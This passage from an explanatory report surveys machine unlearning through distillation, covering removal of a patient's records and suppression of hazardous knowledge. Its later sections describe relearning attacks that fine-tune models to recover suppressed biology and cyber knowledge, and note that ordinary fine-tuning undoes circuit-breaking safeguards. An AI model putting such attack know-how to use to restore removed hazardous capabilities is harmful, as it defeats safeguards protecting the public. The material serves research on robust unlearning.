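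PURGE was about as accurate as a split student that learned from the whole ensemble. With 32 teachers and 32 parts, PURGE scored 97.16% on MNIST and 83.09% on photographs of house numbers, while the split student scored 97.08% and 83.44%. Accuracy falls if A stops contributing after B joins. When each batch of labels came from a single new teacher, a student with one part and 32 teachers lost 7.35 points on the house numbers, compared with 0.18 for PURGE.

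The larger loss of accuracy comes from splitting the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the teacher ensemble was 30.5% accurate, and the students with 32 parts scored about 26% to 27%. Dividing 50,000 photographs among 32 models leaves each with about 16 examples per class. A hospital that split its records this way would have the same difficulty with rare diagnoses.

All the experiments used image classifiers, and the largest, a ResNet50, is much smaller than a modern language model. A student with 32 parts has to run 32 models to answer each question, whereas developers usually distil to get one small model that needs little compute. If the hospital distilled the 32 parts into a single model, that model would depend on every teacher again. The hospital has to choose PURGE before it trains anything, because PURGE can't separate influences that an existing student has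 already mixed.

### Adjusting the student instead of retraining it

Approximate unlearning changes an existing model's parameters so that it resembles a retrained one. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a definition borrowed from differential privacy. For every set R of possible models,

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[adjusted model in R] + δ

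and the same must hold with the two models swapped. At ε = 0 and δ = 0 this is exact removal. Alkhatib and colleagues note that proofs of this kind exist mainly under restrictive assumptions, such as linear models. For a neural student, the hospital would usually have only test results.

Many approximate methods fine-tune the model to do worse on the records it should forget. A distilled student that never saw Varga's notes has no training on them to reverse, because the notes influenced it through the teacher's answers to other questions. The hospital could fine-tune the old student on the corrected teacher's answers. This should bring it closer to a retrained student, but the hospital couldn't prove how close.

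Making the student fail on Varga's record would be the wrong goal. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that a model retrained without a record may still predict it correctly because it learned the pattern from other records. A student that did unusually badly on Varga's record would differ from a retrained one, and that difference could reveal that someone had removed her record.

Testing only a model's answers can also miss information that remains inside the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) distinguishes models that have lost the information from models that still encode it in their intermediate layers and only mask it at the output.

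### Repairing the synthetic dataset

A hospital can search its synthetic notes for Varga's details and delete the matches. It can then certify that a particular string, such as her telephone number, no longer appears, but not that her influence is gone, because a generator trained on her notes may have written all the remaining notes slightly differently. The hospital needs a new dataset from a corrected generator to certify that.

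Removal is much easier if a model that never trained on the records rewrote each note separately. The hospital can then delete Varga's rewritten notes and keep exactly the dataset it would have had without her records. This requires a list linking synthetic notes to patients, and it fails if a later step chose which notes to keep by comparing them with one another. Students that trained on the old dataset still need retraining, but ordinary SISA works for them because the hospital can put all of Varga's rewritten notes in one shard of the student's training data, and no teacher has spread her influence to the other shards.

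### Bounding the influence in advance

If the hospital trained the original teacher with differential privacy and counted all of Varga's notes as one record, the teacher already satisfies the definition of approximate unlearning for her, with the ε and δ used in training. The student and the synthetic dataset do too, because the guarantee carries over to them. The hospital could leave all three unchanged and still state how far they can differ from versions made without her notes.

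That bound is never zero, because at ε = 0 the teacher could learn nothing from the notes. This is why Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of deletion. The bound also weakens as deletion requests accumulate. At ε = 1, removing ten patients can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000, ignoring δ. A hospital that relied on differential privacy would still have to retrain from time to time.

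### Removing some records exposes others

Even perfect removal can harm the patients who stay. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) measured how exposed each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs was to the likelihood ratio attack, then removed the 5,000 most exposed and retrained. Before the removal, at a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of all the training photographs but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that stayed. After the removal, it identified 0.6% of those 45,000, six times the share it found before.

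Removing 5,000 random photographs had almost no effect on the attack's success, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the result. Similar outliers had probably been hiding one another. For ten photographs whose exposure rose sharply, removing all 5,000 outliers raised the attack's average accuracy from 71% to 90%. Removing only the 25 photographs that mattered most to each target raised it to 82%.

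Suppose Varga and one other patient share a rare combination of illnesses. While both are in the data, any trace of that combination in the teacher is weak evidence about either of them. If the other patient has their record deleted, the trace points to Varga. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by choosing which records to have deleted.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found the same effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted email addresses, each appearing once, then gave it 25,000 prompts and collected the addresses it produced. They deleted those addresses from the text, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model and repeated the prompts. The new model produced addresses that the first had not, and it took four rounds before none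 appeared. The newly exposed addresses had been fairly easy for the first model to predict, so it had probably come close to producing them.

New addresses also appeared after the researchers deleted a random tenth. In both cases, the models output more distinct addresses than models retrained on unchanged data, which rules out ordinary variation between runs as the cause. This can be consistent with the result for random photographs, since a few records can become exposed while the overall rate stays the same.

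Large-scale deletion may still reduce the total risk. In another experiment, which sampled the model's outputs more randomly, adding more addresses to the training data increased extraction of the existing ones by a factor of up to about 7.5. Exposure after deletion may also be small in students. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues' second student, distilled without the passages the first had memorised, copied only four passages. But that test looked for exact copies, and neither study of exposure after deletion included a distilled model. So after removing Varga, the hospital should test the new student again for everyone else. Differential privacy would help because its bound holds for any dataset, including the one left after a deletion.

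### Removal does not control what the student says

Varga may care less about how the student model learned her diagnosis than about whether the model outputs it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that policymakers and researchers often confuse removal with output suppression, although neither achieves the other. Removal concerns what went into training, while output suppression makes a model or the system around it less likely to produce certain content.

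Their clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned from people's personal photographs of the character. Similarly, a student model retrained without Varga's notes might use what it learned from other patients' notes to infer her HIV status when a user types in her age and medicines. Removing her notes could be enough if she objects only to their use without her consent, but not if she wants her diagnosis kept secret.

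A filter on the hospital's chatbot could block such answers, but her influence would stay in the parameters, and anyone who downloaded the student could run it without the filter. The filter may also have to store her name and diagnosis, which she asked the hospital to delete, in order to detect the answers it should block.

Triantafillou and colleagues propose separate words for two goals that researchers call unlearning. Untraining removes the effect of particular records, while unlearning removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from other records. Varga is asking for untraining. Stopping the student model from inferring HIV from a list of medicines would require unlearning, which would remove medical knowledge that doctors need. Developers who want to remove hazardous capabilities also need unlearning.

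Alkhatib and colleagues go further than Bogen and colleagues, arguing that the field should stop treating the retrained model as its standard. They would choose a model that trained on someone's data but has a certificate that it won't reveal that person's information over a model that never trained on the data but might reveal it. Their certificates are statistical limits on how often a model gives an unwanted output, calculated from a set of test cases.

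Such a certificate has two weaknesses for Varga. The main example, a conformal method, guarantees only an average rate across cases, so a limit of one disclosure per 1,000 answers could hold even if every disclosure were about her. The guarantee also holds only if future questions resemble the test cases, and an insurer trying to extract her diagnosis would not ask typical questions.

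## Whether distillation leaves hazardous knowledge behind

Language models trained on web text pick up knowledge that could help someone attack computer systems or misuse biology. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it to bring that knowledge out. A developer may therefore want to distill the model into a student that keeps its general ability but lacks the hazardous knowledge.

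Hazardous knowledge comes from a great many documents, whereas Varga's diagnosis comes from a few notes among thousands, and the hospital knows which ones. Nobody has labelled most of the documents behind hazardous knowledge, and removing any one of them makes little difference. A model can also rebuild some of this knowledge from ordinary science and programming.

Developers judge removal by how easily someone can bring the knowledge back. In a relearning test, the tester briefly fine-tunes the model on the unwanted material and measures how fast it improves. Any capable model can learn the material eventually, so the tester compares the tested model's progress with that of a model that never trained on the material.

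### Matching a clean model's answers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used harmless subjects as stand-ins for hazardous ones. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean and keep the English. They also tried to remove multiplication and division from a 300-million-parameter arithmetic model while keeping addition and subtraction. For each task, they also trained a clean model, which they call the oracle.

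They then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both the wanted and the unwanted material. One student started as the original model, which had already learned Korean, and the other started from random parameters. By the end of training, both students gave almost exactly the same probabilities as the oracle.

In the relearning test, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each student for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery at each point, as a determined attacker would. The student that started from the original model's parameters quickly recovered the unwanted ability, while the one that started from random parameters took about as long as the oracle.

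Two models can therefore give the same answers and still differ in what they can quickly learn. In *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Bruce Lee, who led the study, attributes this to the fact that most unlearning methods barely change the parameters, so the structure that supported the ability stays in place and a little fine-tuning reconnects it. This is a serious problem for methods that adjust a model's outputs, because the experiment gave them the best possible target and the knowledge still came back.

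### Distilling from a model that hides what it knows

A developer who had an oracle would simply release it. In practice the developer has only the original model and some way of suppressing the unwanted knowledge. Lee and colleagues tried three such methods:

- Gradient Difference minimises the loss on wanted text minus the loss on unwanted text, so the model gets worse at the unwanted text.
- Maximizing Entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary whenever it reads unwanted text.
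- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted text in a random direction, and keeps its activations on wanted text close to the originals.

All three methods can make a model look as if it has forgotten. Maximizing Entropy raised the language model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the suppressed model predicted Korean little better than chance. A few steps of fine-tuning still restored its performance on Korean.

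Lee and colleagues then used each suppressed model as a teacher. They trained a student of the same size from random parameters, using soft distillation on the original training text. These students relearned the unwanted material much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher answered only 62% of addition and subtraction problems correctly and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems, while the Maximizing Entropy teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. A student apparently needs a teacher that has separated the wanted material from the unwanted material well.

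The student models in the language experiment trained on text that was half Korean, but they did not learn Korean. Their only target was the teacher's probabilities, which were nearly uniform on Korean text. If the developer had added the ordinary training loss, the students would have learned Korean from the text. Developers often combine that loss with the distillation loss, so anyone who uses this method has to drop the ordinary loss or filter the distillation text.

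The teacher must also detect the unwanted material wherever it appears. Korean is easy to detect because it has its own script, but hazardous biology shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology. A teacher could therefore suppress the examples it was shown but answer normally on a related topic those examples didn't cover, and the student would learn that topic.

### UNDO and its cost

Training a student from random parameters costs about as much as training the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged parameters are

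θ_perturbed = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

θ_suppressed stands for the suppressed model's parameters, and N for random numbers of the kind developers use to initialise a new network. The mixing coefficient, α, sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch, but β was only 0.1 in most experiments. If a parameter is 0.5, the random number is −0.2 and α is 0.6, the new value is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.188. Nearly all of the damage comes from shrinking the old parameter, and Lee and colleagues found that β mattered much less than α.

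The damaged model then learns from the suppressed one until it recovers at least 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the wanted material, or has gone through the training data once. To measure how well this works, Lee and colleagues compare performance on the unwanted material after a relearning attack:

robustness = (UNDO − suppression only) / (clean model − suppression only)

If a merely suppressed model solves 80% of multiplications after the attack, the clean model 20% and the UNDO model 35%, then the UNDO model scores 45 points below the suppressed model and the clean model scores 60 points below it. The robustness is 45/60, or 0.75. In the language task, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair. In the arithmetic task, UNDO made little difference until α reached about 0.55.

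At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the compute that retraining would, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The saving in compute is much less certain than the saving in labels, because the compute figure counts training steps and leaves out the extra work of running the teacher in each distillation step. Running a model over a text usually takes about a third as much compute as training it on that text. If the teacher and student are the same size, the total compute is therefore probably 80% to 107% of retraining, unless the developer has already stored the teacher's outputs.

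### Results on hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that tends to accompany hazardous expertise but isn't directly dangerous. Lee and colleagues used its biology and cybersecurity questions to test UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about two billion parameters. They attacked each model with several kinds of fine-tuning and reported the most successful attack. UNDO made Maximizing Entropy and RMU more resistant to relearning in both subjects.

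The repaired models lost some general ability, scoring 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad four-choice test of academic knowledge. Stronger damage would probably have made the models more robust, but they did not recover from it.

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 (used on WMDP) | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the same as guessing |

UNDO clearly beat other robust unlearning methods on language and arithmetic, but on WMDP they reached a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens of distillation, 0.015% of the amount used to train Gemma-2-2B. In the small experiments, repair at an α of 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same shares for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, at least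 1,300 times as many as they used. Their explanation is plausible, and a large developer could check it, but so far the evidence for UNDO's main claim comes from models with at most 300 million parameters.

The WMDP experiment also showed how hard it is to specify what a model should unlearn. When the unlearning methods used the benchmark's own texts, they did well on their training objectives, but the model kept the knowledge that the questions tested. Lee and colleagues suspected that the methods were separating wanted from unwanted texts by superficial differences, so they had another model turn both into questions and answers in the same style. This made subject matter the main difference between them.

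### Keeping the material out of training

A developer can also filter out hazardous text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens of text. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the main training documents. A less strict version sent flagged documents from the last stage of training to a classifier, which restored many of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

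The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous-topic text, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Lee and colleagues had tested their language models with 500 steps and 8 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a company might for harmless reasons. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, but had no effect on the filtered models.

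O'Brien and colleagues also measured knowledge more carefully than Lee and colleagues did. They found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so they added a test of 868 questions that other models could not answer from the choices alone. Lee and colleagues used the full set, on which a model that has lost the knowledge may still score well by using cues in the answer choices.

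Filtering did not stop models from answering well when they were given a passage that contained the answer, because they could still read and reason. Circuit breaking did, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. A distilled student that keeps its teacher's general ability would presumably have the same weakness, and a relearning test without such passages would not detect it.

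Two further studies measured how much fine-tuning it takes to restore filtered knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects. They compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. All three studies compared filtering with methods that suppress knowledge after training.

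| Study | Largest model | Fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Filtered models resisted 305 million tokens, over ten times as much as suppressed models |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 13 times as many tokens after hiding medical tokens as after RMU; 1.5 times after dropping documents |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | 85 to 92 million tokens after filtering; 13 million after RMU |

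These figures support Lee and colleagues' premise that a model that never learned something is slow to learn it later. They also suggest that the advantage depends on how thorough the filter is, since document filtering did only slightly better than RMU in Rathi and Radford's test. Document filtering can miss a few useful sentences in a document about another subject. Rathi and Radford note that users could get basic French from GPT-2, even though its training documents were in English with occasional scraps of French.

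UNDO's main advantage is that it avoids labelling a whole pretraining corpus, which Lee and colleagues argue is often infeasible. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took few resources, which weakens this argument, but labels produced this way are rough. Shilov and colleagues point out that when a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, its precision was 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. UNDO can also be applied to a model that has already been trained, when it is too late to filter the pretraining data.

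### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of UNDO on a larger model. The nearest evidence concerns methods that act during pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. A model trained on unfiltered data would have needed only one 7,000th of the compute to match their largest filtered model on medical text. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, which confines each category of dangerous knowledge to a module that the developer can switch off. At sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, a model with a module switched off behaved much like one trained on filtered data. With both GRAM and filtering, larger models were more resistant to fine-tuning. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any production model.

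*DETER* (2026) reports that filtering the data and also actively pushing the model away from the unwanted subject during pretraining made the knowledge substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did. If that result holds up, a distilled student that only matches a filtered model would no longer be the best available.

These results make it more likely that a student that lacks the knowledge would stay robust at larger sizes. They provide little evidence about whether UNDO can produce such a student, because the developer still has to suppress a large teacher's knowledge completely and repair the student without using too much compute. The breadth of the target may also matter, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

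### Students that start from the old parameters

Many methods that use distillation for unlearning start the student from the model that holds the knowledge. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, take one model and use it twice. The teacher is the model with an added instruction to respond as if it had never known a subject, and the student is the same model without the instruction. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's logits:

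loss = Σ distance( student's logit without the instruction, teacher's logit with it )

The sum covers only the tokens with the highest teacher scores, which keeps small changes elsewhere in the vocabulary from dominating the training. DUET needs very little data. To remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books, Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions about them and 100 unrelated ones. Afterwards, the model's most likely first words were refusals such as "Unfortunately".

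DUET withstood prompts designed to bring the knowledge back, whereas an instruction alone often fails against them. Fine-tuning is a stronger attack. Lee and colleagues' first student, which also started from the original model, relearned quickly even though it had matched a far better teacher. DUET would probably relearn quickly too, unless a relearning test shows otherwise. It could still suit a chatbot whose users can't change its parameters.

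Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, build the teacher from three models. They train two small models, one with the unwanted data and one without, and use the difference between them to correct the large one:

corrected logits = large model's logits + α × (small model without the data − small model with it)

Here α sets the strength of the correction. They then distil the corrected outputs back into the large model. One of their tests, TOFU, concerns invented authors, so it is closer to personal records than WMDP is. Under repeated sampling, the distilled model revealed no more about the forgotten authors than a model retrained without them. This is good evidence that prompts cannot extract the facts, but the student again started from parameters that had learned them.

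Distillation can leave hazardous knowledge in the student even when the developer uses no unlearning method. Developers often start from an existing small model to save compute, and that model has probably already trained on hazardous web text. A teacher whose own hazardous knowledge is suppressed would then train the student to withhold what it knows. Bruce Lee links the benefit of starting from a newly initialized student to subliminal learning, although a different initialization does not always block that kind of transfer.

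Researchers disagree about whether robust removal has to take a lot of compute. Bruce Lee suspects that no low-compute method will work, because removing an ability means rebuilding the structure that supports it. On this view, robust removal requires enough damage to the model, but that damage doesn't guarantee it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers a more hopeful account, based on 50 unlearning runs that each ended with the same fine-tuning attack. Whatever the model forgot before its general performance worsened by 0.1% stayed forgotten, and the attack usually reversed only later forgetting. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduced relearning further by adding a second technique to CIR.

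*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports similar success for a model that reads images. Relearning on 20% of the forgotten images raised accuracy on them only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

These results are a reason to keep looking for methods that need less compute, though resisting one attack is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than relearning it as slowly as a clean model. Lee and colleagues found that methods often withstood some attacks and failed against others. RepNoise, for example, resisted several kinds of fine-tuning but was much more vulnerable when the attacker slightly shrank and perturbed the parameters before fine-tuning.

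*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) uses a damage-and-repair method similar to UNDO's and finds that limited repair only partly restores the knowledge meant to be kept. It therefore uses the repaired copy to guide the model only on unwanted text, and trains the model to keep its original answers on other text. This protects general ability but also keeps the model's parameters close to their original values.

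### Why a good result here may not help Varga

If the hospital used UNDO to remove Varga's notes from its teacher, a relearning test would show little about whether the removal had worked. A model needs a great deal of text to learn Korean, so a head start is easy to see, but it can learn one fact about one patient in a few steps, whether or not it had trained on that fact before. One of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested learned about an invented drug from a single copy of a record. A more useful test would fine-tune the model on some of Varga's notes and check whether it began to reproduce facts from the other notes sooner than a model that had not previously trained on any of them.

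*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes membership tests as a search for traces of the forgotten data, whereas relearning attacks show whether someone can recover the knowledge. A model can pass the relearning test and fail the membership test. If the hospital suppresses everything its teacher knows about HIV and distils a new student from random parameters, the student might relearn HIV medicine as slowly as a clean model. But the teacher trained on Varga's notes, and the student also learns from its answers about her other illnesses. Those answers may still carry slight traces of the notes, as the answers about red photographs did for the parrot.

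Suppression can create a membership signal, because unusually bad predictions reveal the removal. Gradient Difference raised the loss on Korean to 35.13 per token, compared with 12.45 for a uniform guess over all tokens. A model that had never been trained on Korean would not assign such low probability to the correct tokens.

Conversely, if a filter removes every hazardous document, a membership test on those documents can do no better than chance, because they had no effect on the parameters. The model may still relearn the subject quickly from its knowledge of related science. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering makes the parameters independent of the excluded data but doesn't determine how fast the model will learn from such data later. In an experiment on the *Deep Ignorance* models, rewriting some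 parameters without changing the outputs changed which model relearned faster. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on the form in which the parameters are written, so it doesn't directly measure what information remains.

UNDO's savings for hazardous knowledge mostly disappear for a patient's record. The hospital already knows which notes are Varga's, so UNDO saves it no labeling. UNDO would also take nearly as much compute as retraining the teacher without her notes, and only retraining removes her influence exactly. At an α of 0.6, the student starts with 40% of the value of each of the old teacher's parameters, and her notes may have shaped all of them.
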